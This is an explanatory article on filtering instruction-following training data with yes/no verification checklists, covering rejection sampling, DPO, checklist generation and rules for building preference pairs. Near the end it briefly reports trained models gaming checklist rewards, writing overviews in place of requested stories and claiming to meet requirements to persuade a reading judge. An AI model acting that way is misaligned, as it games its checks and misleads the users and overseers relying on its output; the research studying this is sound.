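# Filtering training data with verification questions: rejection sampling and preference learning for instruction following

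## What does it mean to filter training data with verification questions?

Filtering with verification questions is a way of choosing which responses a language model should learn from. A model writes several responses to the same instruction. A second language model or a short program then answers a list of yes/no questions about each response, one for every requirement in the instruction. Developers train on the responses that pass. They can also pair a passing response with a failing one and train the model to prefer the one that passed.

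Filtering is needed because much training text now comes from models rather than people. In *Self-Play with Execution Feedback*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2024) explain that both older sources of data have problems, because human annotators struggle to write complex instructions in quantity and responses copied from a stronger model repeat that model's mistakes. A model can write hundreds of thousands of responses, but some will ignore part of the instruction, and there are too many for people to check them all.

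### One instruction, four candidates

*ULTRAIF* (An, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates its method with the instruction "In Shakespeare's tone, recommend me ten Chinese books." The instruction contains three constraints, or checkable requirements: the response must be in Shakespeare's tone, list ten books, and include only Chinese ones. Each constraint gets its own verification question. The paper gives "Is the response written in Shakespeare's tone?" for the first. The other two might read "Does the response recommend exactly ten books?" and "Is every recommended book Chinese?" Together, the three questions form the instruction's checklist.

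Suppose a model answers the instruction four times. The four responses, or candidates, are invented for illustration.

| Candidate | Shakespeare's tone? | Exactly ten books? | Every book Chinese? | Constraints met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Elizabethan English, ten Chinese novels | yes | yes | yes | 3 of 3 |
| B: plain modern English, ten Chinese novels | no | yes | yes | 2 of 3 |
| C: Elizabethan English, ten books, one of them the Japanese *Tale of Genji* | yes | yes | no | 2 of 3 |
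| D: plain modern English, six Chinese novels | no | no | yes | 1 of 3 |

A short program could count the books if they came as a numbered list, but checking for Shakespeare's tone requires a judge, which is a language model that reads the response and answers the question.

The filter is the rule that turns the answers into a decision. The simplest filter keeps a candidate only if every answer is yes, so it keeps A and discards B, C and D. To build preference pairs, developers can use A as the chosen response and any of the other three as the rejected one. These pairs differ in their margin, the number of constraints the chosen response meets minus the number the rejected one meets. The margin is one when A is paired with B or C, and two when it is paired with D. A looser filter could also pair B as the chosen response with D as the rejected one, but the model would then learn to prefer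 a response that itself ignores the request for Shakespeare. B and C both meet two constraints, so counting gives no reason to prefer either.

### What a single score hides

Candidate C lists ten books in good Elizabethan English but includes one Japanese title. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) compared yes/no questions with an ordinary five-point scale, on which a 4 meant a mostly accurate and comprehensive response that might contain slight errors. That describes C well, so a filter that kept everything rated 4 or above would put C into the training set, and the rating would not show which requirement C had failed. With yes/no questions, C gets a no for that requirement. *InFoBench* applies its questions strictly. If an instruction asks for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, a single two-sentence review is enough to make the answer no.

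The researchers also measured whether people agree more when they answer questions than when they give a score. Three experts assessed five models' responses to 50 instructions, first on the five-point scale and then with the questions. The researchers used each set of assessments to determine which of two models had done better on each instruction, then measured the experts' agreement with Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance agreement, 1 is perfect). Agreement was 0.284 with the five-point scale and 0.532 with the questions, which still counts as only moderate. Because the experts always gave the overall score first, they knew the responses better by the time they reached the questions, which may explain part of the difference.

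A checklist yields two measures. Full satisfaction is whether a response meets every constraint; partial satisfaction is the share of constraints that it meets. Among the four candidates, one in four achieves full satisfaction, while average partial satisfaction is 8 out of 12, or 67%. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, define the two rates for *m* instructions with *n* constraints each:

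$$\text{full} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\prod_{j=1}^{n} s_i^j \qquad\qquad \text{partial} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n} s_i^j$$

Here $s_i^j$ is 1 if the response to instruction *i* meets constraint *j*, and 0 otherwise. The left-hand formula multiplies these values, so a response that fails any constraint scores 0 overall.

The gap between the two rates tends to grow with the number of constraints. If a model met each constraint independently 90% of the time, it would fully satisfy 73% of instructions with three constraints and 53% of those with six. Real failures are not independent, but the measured gap is still large. On *CFBench* (2024), a benchmark of constraint following, DeepSeek-V3 meets 89.0% of constraints but fully satisfies only 64.8% of instructions. On the benchmark's hard set, the figures are 83.1% and 46.0%. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports that performance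 declines as instructions accumulate, whether in one prompt or over several turns.

### Training on the responses that pass

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce given responses. A model handles text as tokens, pieces of roughly a short word each, and at every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the model's parameters so that the token which actually comes next in the example gains probability. Over a whole response, the quantity to minimise is

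$$-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model, with parameters $\theta$, gives to response *y* after instruction *x*. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, points out that pretraining uses the same loss. The difference is that in SFT developers mask the tokens of the instruction, so the model learns to write answers and not to write prompts.

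This loss trains the model to imitate the whole of any response that passes the filter, because it cannot mark part of a response as wrong. If candidate B got into the training set, SFT would make its ten suitable titles more likely, but it would also make modern English more likely after a request for Shakespeare.

Rejection sampling means sampling several candidates and keeping for training only those that pass the filter. The name comes from computational statistics, where a distribution that is hard to sample can be sampled by drawing from an easier one and rejecting the draws that fail a test. Here the hard distribution is good responses to the instruction, and the easy one is whatever the model writes. In Lambert's account, developers pick the instructions, sample candidates from the current model, score them, and run SFT on the best. They usually set the sampling temperature, which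 controls how random the output is, between 0.7 and 1.0, and successful implementations have drawn 10 to 30 or more candidates per instruction. Early uses include OpenAI's WebGPT and Meta's Llama 2 chat models.

The scorer in this standard recipe is a reward model, a network that gives each response a single number. A common rule keeps the highest-scoring candidate for each instruction, so every instruction contributes an example, however poor its best candidate. With a checklist, a rule that requires a yes to every question can leave an instruction with no example. If the model had produced only B, C and D, the Shakespeare instruction would have dropped out of the training set. The yield is the share of instructions that still have an example or a pair after filtering. A hard case is an instruction for which the model seldom produces a response that meets every requirement.

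### Training on pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) makes use of the failures too. Before it, developers who wanted to train on comparisons first fitted a reward model to them and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a single loss, computed directly on the pairs, pursues the same objective:

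$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{(x,\,y_c,\,y_r)\in\mathcal{D}} \log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_c) - h(y_r)\,]\big)$$

$$\text{with}\quad h(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The symbols are these:

- *x* is the instruction, $y_c$ the chosen response (candidate A, say) and $y_r$ the rejected one (candidate B).
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $|\mathcal{D}|$ their number, so the loss is an average over all pairs.
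- $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy that is normally the model as SFT left it.
- $h(y)$ is the shift of a response: how far its log-probability now lies above or below its log-probability under the reference model.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.
- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how closely training holds the model to the reference; a larger $\beta$ allows less drift.

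The two models are identical at the start, so the shift of every response is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of A and halves that of B, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the expression inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.139 and the loss falls to about 0.626. Updates are largest for pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

The derivation starts from the Bradley-Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that one response beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rafailov and colleagues express the reward of a response as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the instruction, where $\pi$ is the best model for that reward. Both responses in a pair share that term, so it cancels in the difference, and no separate reward model is necessary.

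The formula doesn't account for how many more constraints the rejected response broke, so it treats "A over B" and "A over D" the same way, even though B broke one constraint and D broke two. It also leaves out the reason for the preference. B loses to A on tone, but the two will also differ in length, order and choice of titles, and training reinforces all of those differences together. Because the loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, it can fall while the chosen response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster. Lambert calls this preference displacement and notes that its practical effect is not well understood.

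### From grading models to choosing data

Decomposed yes/no questions were first used to grade finished models. For InFoBench, experts broke 500 instructions into 2,250 questions, discussing them until they agreed that each was clear and tested one thing. Qin and colleagues then had GPT-4 answer the questions for a sample of 50 instructions. It matched the human experts' majority answer 89% of the time and cost $19.40, compared with $1,416 for the experts. The low price made the idea usable for training data, where a person or model must answer every question for every candidate response.

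Later in 2024, Dong and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team took the step from grading responses to filtering them. Their method, AutoIF, uses code instead of a judge. A language model writes new instructions, programs that check whether a response follows them, and test cases for the programs. AutoIF discards instructions whose programs fail to run or disagree with the test cases, then runs the remaining programs on the responses. Responses that pass more than half of the programs for their instruction can be used for SFT. They can also be the chosen responses in DPO, paired with responses that pass none. The method is limited to constraints that code can verify. One of the paper's examples asks for text in a Shakespearean style of no more than 50 tokens, and a simple program can check the length but not the style.

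An and colleagues took up that problem in 2025. Inspired by Qin and colleagues, they generate a question for each constraint and have a language model use the questions to sort candidates for both SFT and DPO. The same kind of checklist has since spread well beyond filtering, mostly under the name "rubrics". The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls yes/no criteria "atomic", to separate them from "analytic" rubrics, which score several dimensions, and "holistic" ones, which give a single verdict. Lambert describes the growing use of rubrics as rewards in reinforcement learning, where the answers drive the model's updates directly rather than only selecting the data, as they do in a filter.

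### The benchmarks

Five benchmarks matter for judging what these filters achieve, and they differ in who does the scoring.

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark scored by code. It has 541 prompts and 25 types of checkable constraint, such as word limits and forbidden words. "Prompt-level" accuracy is the share of prompts whose constraints are all met, and "instruction-level" accuracy is the share of all constraints met. GPT-4 scored 76.9% and 83.6% on these measures in November 2023. Both have a strict and a loose version. The loose version also accepts a response that passes after the program removes markdown asterisks, the first line or the last line. This prevents an opening like "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure, but it can also let a real violation pass. Developers still report these measures,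 for example in *Jais 2* (2026), which covers a family of Arabic-centred models. Code also scores Multi-IF, which extends IFEval to 4,501 conversations in eight languages, according to the survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025). Each conversation has three turns.

InFoBench uses a judge model, and its main score is the share of all its questions answered yes, so an instruction with eight questions counts for more than one with three. HealthBench also uses a judge model. It has 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries were involved. FollowBench, which has 820 instructions with one to five constraints each, uses programs to score closed-ended tasks and GPT-4 to score open-ended ones.

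This difference affects how to interpret a higher score. A model trained on data that a judge selected may do better on InFoBench partly because it has learned what judges accept. IFEval and Multi-IF don't have this problem, but they can't be used to distinguish candidate A from candidate B, because B's only fault is its tone.

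## Where do the questions come from, and what makes a good one?

A filter can only enforce the constraints its questions cover. The three questions in the Shakespeare example were easy to write by hand, but a developer with 100,000 instructions needs a model to write the questions, and the model can make mistakes. It can combine two constraints in one question, so that a "no" doesn't show which one failed. It can check for something the user never requested. It can also omit a constraint, so that a response that violates it can still pass.

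In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan and colleagues (2025) want checklists where a response is acceptable if and only if every answer is yes. The questions must therefore be comprehensive, covering most of what matters for quality, and natural, following from the instruction. Each question should also be atomic, testing one thing, and objective enough to check automatically. Viswanathan and colleagues stress these last two properties because earlier work found that rewarding a bad response often harms reinforcement learning more than failing to reward a good one.

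*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) adds that a question should be self-contained. The paper's judge sees the response and a single question but not the instruction, so the question has to be "Is the response in Shakespeare's tone?" rather than "Is the response in the requested tone?"

### Taking real instructions apart

An and colleagues get questions from real user requests in ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had with GPT-4 and then shared. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits each instruction into a simpler instruction, the constraint it removed, and a question that checks whether a response meets that constraint. The Shakespeare instruction becomes "Recommend me ten Chinese books", the constraint "In Shakespeare's tone", and the question about tone. The model can split the same instruction again by removing the number or the nationality. The whole collection gave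 about 200,000 training examples.

They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the reverse task: given the simpler instruction, write the original one together with its question. The resulting model, UltraComposer, can add a constraint to a new instruction and supply the question in the same step. Developers can feed its output back in to add another constraint:

$$x^{(n)} \to \big(x^{(n+1)},\, q^{(n+1)}\big), \qquad Q^{(n+1)} = Q^{(n)} \cup \{q^{(n+1)}\}$$

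Here $x^{(n)}$ is the instruction after *n* rounds, $q^{(n+1)}$ the question for the newest constraint, and $Q^{(n)}$ the checklist so far.

Because UltraComposer was trained on real requests, An and colleagues expect its constraints to fit the instructions, and they don't check for conflicts. AutoIF attaches constraints to randomly selected user queries, which can produce conflicts such as a request for a news article of no more than two words. Dong and colleagues therefore have a model score how well the constraint, query and response fit together from 1 to 10, and they discard anything below 8. In An and colleagues' comparison, 85% of UltraComposer's SFT data survived the whole process, against 20% for AutoIF. The higher survival rate lowers the cost of producing data, but it doesn't show that the questions are good, since vague questions that almost any response passes would also raise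 it.

As the equations above show, UltraComposer writes a question only for the constraint it adds. If it starts from "Recommend me ten Chinese books" and adds Shakespeare's tone, the checklist contains one question, about tone, so Candidate C would pass despite its Japanese title.

### Asking how responses fail

Viswanathan and colleagues leave the instructions as they are and write a full checklist of questions for each one. They compare two methods. The direct method prompts a model to extract a checklist from the instruction. The failure-based method, which they call "candidate-based", first collects responses of varying quality, then prompts a model to list all the ways the responses could fail and turn these into questions. The model also gives each question a weight from 0 to 100 for its importance.

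They rated both kinds of checklist on instructions from InFoBench, manually for 50 instructions from its easier half and with GPT-4o for all 500.

| | Direct, manual | Failure-based, manual | Direct, GPT-4o | Failure-based, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall (%) | 38.0 | 56.0 | 40.6 | 51.2 |
| Atomic | 68.0 | 90.0 | 98.6 | 99.0 |
| Comprehensive | 74.0 | 82.0 | 69.2 | 64.8 |
| Objective | 88.5 | 91.9 | 88.9 | 89.7 |
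| Natural | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 85.1 |

The failure-based checklists scored higher overall in both the manual and the GPT-4o ratings. Most of their advantage in the manual ratings was in atomicity, at 90 against 68, where GPT-4o found almost no difference. On comprehensiveness, which matters a great deal for a filter, the failure-based method scored higher than the direct one in the manual ratings but lower in GPT-4o's, so it is unclear which method leaves out fewer requirements.

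The researchers next used each kind of checklist to rank responses and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the resulting preference pairs. They call the method reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF), although the training algorithm is DPO. Full satisfaction on FollowBench rose from 71.4% to 72.8% with direct checklists and to 75.3% with failure-based ones. Both kinds raised the InFoBench score from 78.1% to about 84%. Direct checklists lowered the score on IFEval's strict prompt-level measure from 72.5% to 69.5%, while failure-based ones left it almost unchanged at 72.6%. The researchers observed moderate variation between their trained models on IFEval, so the FollowBench result is probably the better guide. They suggest that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions, so a checklist that mostly repeats the instruction gave it little new information.

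Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, object to deriving questions from sample responses. If every sample meets a requirement, or every sample violates it, nothing draws the model's attention to it. For example, if all the sampled responses to the Shakespeare instruction listed only Chinese books, the model might write no question about nationality, and a later response that included *The Tale of Genji* would pass. Liu and Wang's generator uses only the instruction to work out what the user wants, which requirements are explicit or implied, and how a response could fail while looking relevant.

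### Combining models and making the questions harder

In *RubricHub*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built about 110,000 checklists in three stages. In the first, a model writes questions for an instruction from a reference response and a set of principles, including atomicity and clear wording. In the second, the researchers pool questions from several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, because each model misses different things. A model then merges duplicates and resolves conflicts.

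The third stage makes the checklist harder. A model compares two responses that already score well and writes new questions about what separates an excellent response from an exceptional one. Li and colleagues' example starts with "Is the code correct?" and ends with a question about whether the code handles an edge case in linear time. The finished checklists are long, averaging more than 30 questions for writing and medical instructions, although the principles set a maximum of 25. Even Qwen3-235B, a much larger model than those Li and colleagues trained, scores about 60% of the available points.

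To see what each stage contributes, the researchers added them one at a time and trained Qwen3-14B-Base with each version of the questions. They tested the models on two medical benchmarks.

| Questions used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model, simple prompt | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| + principles and reference response | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| + several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| + harder questions | 66.2 | 79.5 |

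Every stage helped, and the harder questions gave the largest gain on LLMEval-Med. However, these scores come from reinforcement learning, where each question passed adds to the reward. A very hard question is useful there because it still separates good responses from better ones. In a filter that requires a yes to every question, the same question could reject a response that does everything the user asked. The results therefore support using the first two stages for filtering more clearly than the third. The comparison also did not include a benchmark of explicit constraints.

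Li and colleagues also found that adding questions about mistakes, and deducting points for the mistakes a response made, lowered the HealthBench score from 66.2 to 63.2. They attribute the drop to judges being less accurate on negative questions, which is a reason to ask whether a response gets something right instead of whether it makes an error.

### Program or judge

In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) compared using a program with using a judge to answer verification questions. They counted how often each method correctly identified which of two responses followed the instruction better.

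| Who checks | Length, format and keywords | Style and content | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| Judge only (QwQ-32B) | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Programs for the first group, judge for the second | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the lower figures suggest that giving both responses the same verdict counts as an error. The judge did especially badly on length and keywords, where the answer depends on counting.

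The difference was smaller when the researchers used these methods as rewards in reinforcement learning. The trained model scored 84.5% on IFEval's strict prompt-level measure with programs and a judge, 81.7% with a judge alone, and 74.7% with programs alone. Programs alone also lowered its full satisfaction on CFBench from 63% to 59%. About 78% of the constraints in the training data need a judge, so a checklist limited to programs omits most of what these instructions ask for.

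Programs can be wrong too, because a model writes them. AutoIF checks its programs and test cases against each other. A program stays only if it passes more than half of the test cases, and a test case stays only if more than half of the programs pass it. This catches isolated mistakes, but it can miss a mistake repeated throughout, because the same model wrote both the programs and the tests. If the model always treats a limit of 50 tokens as 50 words, the programs will still pass the tests. AutoIF therefore adds a second check, back-translation. The model writes down the instruction that a finished program appears to enforce, and another model compares this with the original. If the two contradict each other, AutoIF discards the instruction.

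Dong and colleagues removed these checks one at a time and retrained Qwen2-7B. With all three checks, the model's loose prompt-level score on IFEval was 46.6%. The score fell by 1.6 points without the cross-check between programs and tests, 0.8 without back-translation, and 1.4 without the score for conflicting requests. Removing all three lowered it by 2.2 points, less than the sum of the separate drops, so the checks seem to catch some of the same errors.

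RLCF uses code more cautiously. Its prompt instructs the model to write a program only when the program can check the requirement exactly, and to leave about 95% of cases to a human expert. In practice, a judge replaces the expert. The judge also scores questions that have a program, from 0 to 100, and RLCF averages that score with the program's result (100 for yes, 0 for no).

One of the paper's examples shows why a judge may need to check responses that a program passes. The instruction asks for a Spanish translation of a greeting, and one response is a jumble of fragments in several languages. The program gave it 100, the same as a correct translation, while the judge gave it 0. Averaging the two scores helps here, but it can also give partial credit to a response that the program correctly failed. If a program finds 300 words where the limit is 200, and the judge gives the length 80 out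 of 100, the response receives 40 for a constraint it violated. A filter could avoid both problems by treating the program's fails as final and sending its passes to the judge.

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, combining the judge with programs gave the highest full satisfaction rate on FollowBench, 75.3%, compared with 73.8% for the judge alone and 73.6% for programs alone. The base version of the model, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, did better without programs. Its FollowBench rate was 55.3% without them and 51.7% with them, and on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general user requests, it won 23.1% of comparisons without them and 19.4% with them. This may be because a base model writes more malformed text, which can pass a narrow check of form, as the jumbled translation did. The experiment doesn't test this explanation.

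Liu and Wang let the judge decide for each question whether to run code. In one of their cases, the instruction requires the letter *p* at least 15 times. One response has 16 and the other has 13. Their judge counted with a program and preferred the correct response in all six runs, while a judge that only read the responses preferred the wrong one every time, regardless of their order. A judge that only reads can also be persuaded by a response's claim to meet the requirements, which would not affect a program's count. When Liu and Wang used the reading-only judge as the reward in reinforcement learning, 56 of the trained model's 541 IFEval responses explicitly made such a claim, compared with one before training.

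### What an incomplete checklist lets through

In their first experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues noticed that training on checklists sometimes led the model to write a high-level overview of a response instead of the response itself. Asked for a story with three characters and a surprise ending, such a model might describe the story instead of writing it. The overview can earn a yes to every question on the checklist because it mentions everything the questions cover, and none of them is about whether the response is a story.

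To stop this, the researchers added one general question to every checklist and gave it the maximum weight of 100. It asks whether the response directly addresses the request without excessive or off-topic information, and whether its style suits the context. The question breaks their own rule about atomicity by combining two requirements. Because the score is a weighted average, a response could fail this question and still score well if the checklist has many others. A filter that requires every answer to be yes would reject that response.

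Viswanathan and colleagues discovered the problem only after training. Tkachenko and colleagues look for gaps in a checklist beforehand, with a pipeline that can use any language model. It writes five draft checklists, selects one and takes useful questions from the others. Three further checks then look for what is still missing:

- A model splits the instruction into its separate requirements and writes questions for those that the checklist doesn't fully cover. This would supply the questions about "ten" and "Chinese" that UltraComposer leaves out.
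- A model writes deliberately bad responses that the checklist might miss. A reviewer that sees only the instruction and one such response lists its defects, and a model turns any new ones into questions.
- A model writes a response designed to pass every question. The reviewer lists what a good answer would still need, and this too becomes new questions.

The last check comes closest to the overview problem, because it looks for responses that satisfy the checklist without satisfying the user.

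The pipeline then removes bad questions. It compares how often responses from a stronger and a weaker model pass each one:

$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of the stronger model on } c \;-\; \text{pass rate of the weaker model on } c$$

The pipeline deletes question *c* if $e(c)$ is below −0.10, which means the weaker model passes it noticeably more often than the stronger one. It also deletes any question that a model flags as one an evasive or weak response could pass. Response rankings from the resulting checklists agreed with those from expert-written checklists 9% better than the best competing method's rankings did. Qwen3.5-9B also scored 4.5% better on HealthBench when trained with these checklists than with the strongest alternative.

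Tkachenko and colleagues advise against including basic questions that every existing model would pass. This makes sense for ranking responses, since such questions don't separate them. But they may be useful in a training filter, because a question that every response passes today may catch a failure in the next round. The overviews, for example, appeared after training had changed the model.

### How close the questions come to an expert's

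In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked experts to write two to ten yes/no questions for each instruction without seeing any responses. Judges then compared 1,147 pairs of responses, many chosen because the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. They picked the better response 27 percentage points more often with the experts' questions than with questions written by models. Using more computation for the models' questions did little to narrow the gap.

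Zhang and colleagues find that models are good at checking explicit instructions but miss requirements that a person would infer. For example, a request to explain blockchain to one's grandparents implies that the answer should avoid jargon, and a walking tour for elderly people needs rest breaks and accessible routes. A checklist built only from stated constraints, like UltraComposer's, has no questions about these implied requirements.

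A more direct comparison matches the questions themselves. Recall is the share of the expert's questions that also appear in the generated checklist, and precision is the share of generated questions that match one of the expert's. Liu and Wang measured both on the benchmark's instruction-following tasks, where their generator reached 47.2% recall and 48.3% precision. Two generators that had learned from contrasts between good and bad responses scored lower on both, with precision of at most 31.9%. This fits Liu and Wang's objection to response-based questions, although the generators also differ in size and training data. On ordinary chat requests, their generator's recall was only 31.1%. A generator that recovers less than half of an expert's list probably misses some real requirements, although an unmatched question isn't necessarily a bad one, since two experts might also choose different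 questions.

Good checklists are also harder to generate for specialist subjects. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) found that generated checklists for health questions captured the general intent but lacked the detailed clinical criteria in human-written ones. Showing the model a few human-written checklists helped slightly, and choosing those written for similar requests helped more.

Training a generator to separate good responses from bad ones can make its checklists less faithful to the instruction. Liu and Wang trained theirs further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever its questions led the judge to the response that people preferred. Its average accuracy across preference benchmarks rose from 68.1% to 69.1%, but on instruction-following tasks its recall of the experts' questions fell from 47.2% to 39.2%. Many of the questions it stopped generating were about explicit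 requirements, such as writing entirely in Spanish. Questions about general qualities, such as accuracy, replaced them.

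## How do the answers decide what enters the training set?

Two teams can get the same answers to the same questions about the same responses and still train on different data if they use different rules to decide what enters the training set.

An invented set of scores makes the differences easier to see. It covers five instructions, each with two candidates and three questions weighted 50, 30 and 20 by importance. Instruction 1 is the Shakespeare request, where the question about tone has the largest weight, and 1A and 1B are the earlier candidates A and B. A judge has scored every candidate from 0 to 100 on each question. Where a rule needs a yes or no, a score of 50 or more counts as yes.

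| Candidate | Question 1 (weight 50) | Question 2 (30) | Question 3 (20) | Share of weight with a yes | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | 95 | 90 | 90 | 1.0 | 92.5 |
| 1B | 10 | 90 | 85 | 0.5 | 49.0 |
| 2A | 90 | 95 | 85 | 1.0 | 90.5 |
| 2B | 85 | 90 | 90 | 1.0 | 87.5 |
| 3A | 85 | 90 | 20 | 0.8 | 73.5 |
| 3B | 80 | 15 | 80 | 0.7 | 60.5 |
| 4A | 85 | 75 | 55 | 1.0 | 76.0 |
| 4B | 80 | 70 | 45 | 0.8 | 70.0 |
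| 5A | 60 | 30 | 20 | 0.5 | 43.0 |
| 5B | 40 | 35 | 25 | 0.0 | 35.5 |

Five rules pick five different training sets from these candidates:

| Rule | What enters the training set |
|---|---|
| Every answer is yes | 1A, 2A, 2B, 4A |
| Best response, if above 0.6 | 1A, 2A or 2B (a tie), 3A, 4A |
| A pass paired with a fail | 1A over 1B, 4A over 4B |
| The 40% of pairs that differ most on one question | 1A over 1B, 3A over 3B |
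| Better on some constraint, worse on none | 1A over 1B, 4A over 4B, 5A over 5B |

### Keeping single responses

A filter that requires a yes to every question keeps 4A, which barely met its last constraint. It also drops instruction 3 altogether, although 3A met the two most important constraints.

Li and colleagues use a threshold instead. To build their SFT data for RubricHub, they:

1. sample six responses to each instruction from GPT-5.1;
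2. add up the weights of the questions that a response passes, and divide by the highest possible total;
3. keep the best response if its score is above 0.6, and otherwise discard the instruction.

Filtering by a score threshold produced 30,000 examples. A threshold suits these checklists because they are long and deliberately hard, so few responses would pass every question. But it's a loose filter for explicit constraints. A response could fail 11 of 30 equally weighted questions and still enter the training set, even if one of those 11 checked a word limit that the user cared about. Sampling more candidates helps. The average score of the best response rose from 63.5 out of 100 with one candidate to 79.5 with twelve.

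A higher threshold discards a lot of data. *GraphForge* (2026) trains agents to produce documents such as spreadsheets and reports from a folder of files. It samples four attempts at each task and keeps the best one only if it scores above 0.95. After a further check for faulty behaviour, such as repeated tool calls, 462 of 2,000 tasks remained.

Stricter filtering does not always train a better model. Dong and colleagues varied the share of AutoIF's programs that a response had to pass. Raising the share reduced the amount of SFT data, and the trained model did best at a share of 0.8 and worse when responses had to pass every program. They explain this as a trade-off between quality and quantity. Faulty programs could also contribute, since a single one can reject a good response when every program must be passed.

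### Building pairs

An and colleagues pair a response that passes with one that fails. Their judge receives the instruction, a response and the questions in one prompt, and writes a short justification with each YES or NO. They don't specify how the answers combine, so the example here assumes that a pass means a YES to every question.

This rule needs both outcomes. Instruction 2 gives no pair because both candidates passed, and instructions 3 and 5 give none because neither did. If each response passes with probability *s*, independently of the others, the chance that *K* responses include at least one pass and one fail is

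$$1 - s^K - (1-s)^K$$

With four responses, the chance of getting at least one pass and one fail is 88% when the pass rate *s* is 0.5, but only 19% when *s* is 0.95 or 0.05. Requiring both therefore removes most of the very easy instructions as well as most of the very hard ones.

RLCF has no pass mark. Viswanathan and colleagues build its pairs as follows:

1. Sample two responses to each instruction from the model they want to train.
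2. Ask the judge for 25 scores from 0 to 100 on each question and take the mean. If the question has a program, average this mean with the program's result.
3. Calculate each response's average across the checklist, using the importance weights.
4. For each pair, find the question on which the two responses differ most. Keep the 40% of pairs where this difference is largest.
5. Make the response with the higher weighted average the chosen one.

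In symbols, with $s_i(y)$ as the score of response *y* on question *i* and $w_i$ as the question's weight, step 3 calculates *S* and step 4 ranks the pairs by *d*:

$$S(y) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, s_i(y)}{\sum_i w_i} \qquad\qquad d = \max_i \big|\,s_i(y_1) - s_i(y_2)\,\big|$$

For instruction 3, *d* selects the pair because the responses differ by 75 points on question 2, and *S* makes 3A the chosen response because question 2 has more weight than question 3. DPO then favours 3A, which violates the third constraint, over a response that meets it. Instruction 4 drops out because the largest difference between its candidates is 10 points, even though only 4A meets every constraint. Excluding it is reasonable if the judge's scores are noisy.

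The 40% rule also keeps the same share of pairs however good or bad the responses are. It leaves about 52,000 pairs from 130,000 instructions.

*IF-RewardBench* (2026), a benchmark for testing judges, keeps a pair only if one response Pareto-dominates the other, meaning it does at least as well on every constraint and better on at least one. This rule would exclude the pair from instruction 3. Annotators also remove ambiguous pairs, such as those where the response that follows fewer constraints is better written. The Pareto rule's weakness for training is that it accepts 5A over 5B, so the chosen response can still violate most of the instruction.

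Some developers therefore require both a good chosen response and a clear score difference between the chosen and rejected responses. In the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a Japanese language model, a judge scores the responses, and the highest-scoring one becomes the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. For ordinary helpfulness data, the top score must be above 6 and the difference at least 2. The developers also exclude pairs where one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other, to limit what the model learns about length.

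Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, apply a similar idea to checklists for questions about images. They mark some questions as essential. A chosen response can miss an extra detail, but it must get full credit on every essential question, except that one may get partial credit. A rejected response must fail an essential question or get only partial credit on at least two. The two responses' total scores must also differ by a minimum amount. For each instruction, the researchers take the four qualifying pairs with the largest score differences, using no response more than twice.

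### Repeating DPO with harder instructions

As a model improves, it fails fewer of its old instructions, and pairs become harder to find. An and colleagues run DPO in three rounds with increasingly hard instructions. In each round, UltraComposer adds constraints, the judge sorts new responses into passes and fails, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. The trained model becomes the reference model for the next round.

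The starting model was Llama-3.1-8B after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct wrote and judged the responses. The table includes the instruction-following part of LiveBench, a general benchmark for language models.

| Training | IFEval, strict prompt-level | Multi-IF, first turn | Multi-IF, third turn | LiveBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 54.0 | 52.6 | 22.3 | 42.2 |
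| DPO, round 1 | 55.5 | 56.1 | 24.4 | 42.2 |
| DPO, round 2 | 55.1 | 57.3 | 26.3 | 47.2 |
| DPO, round 3 | 56.8 | 57.1 | 26.1 | 45.7 |
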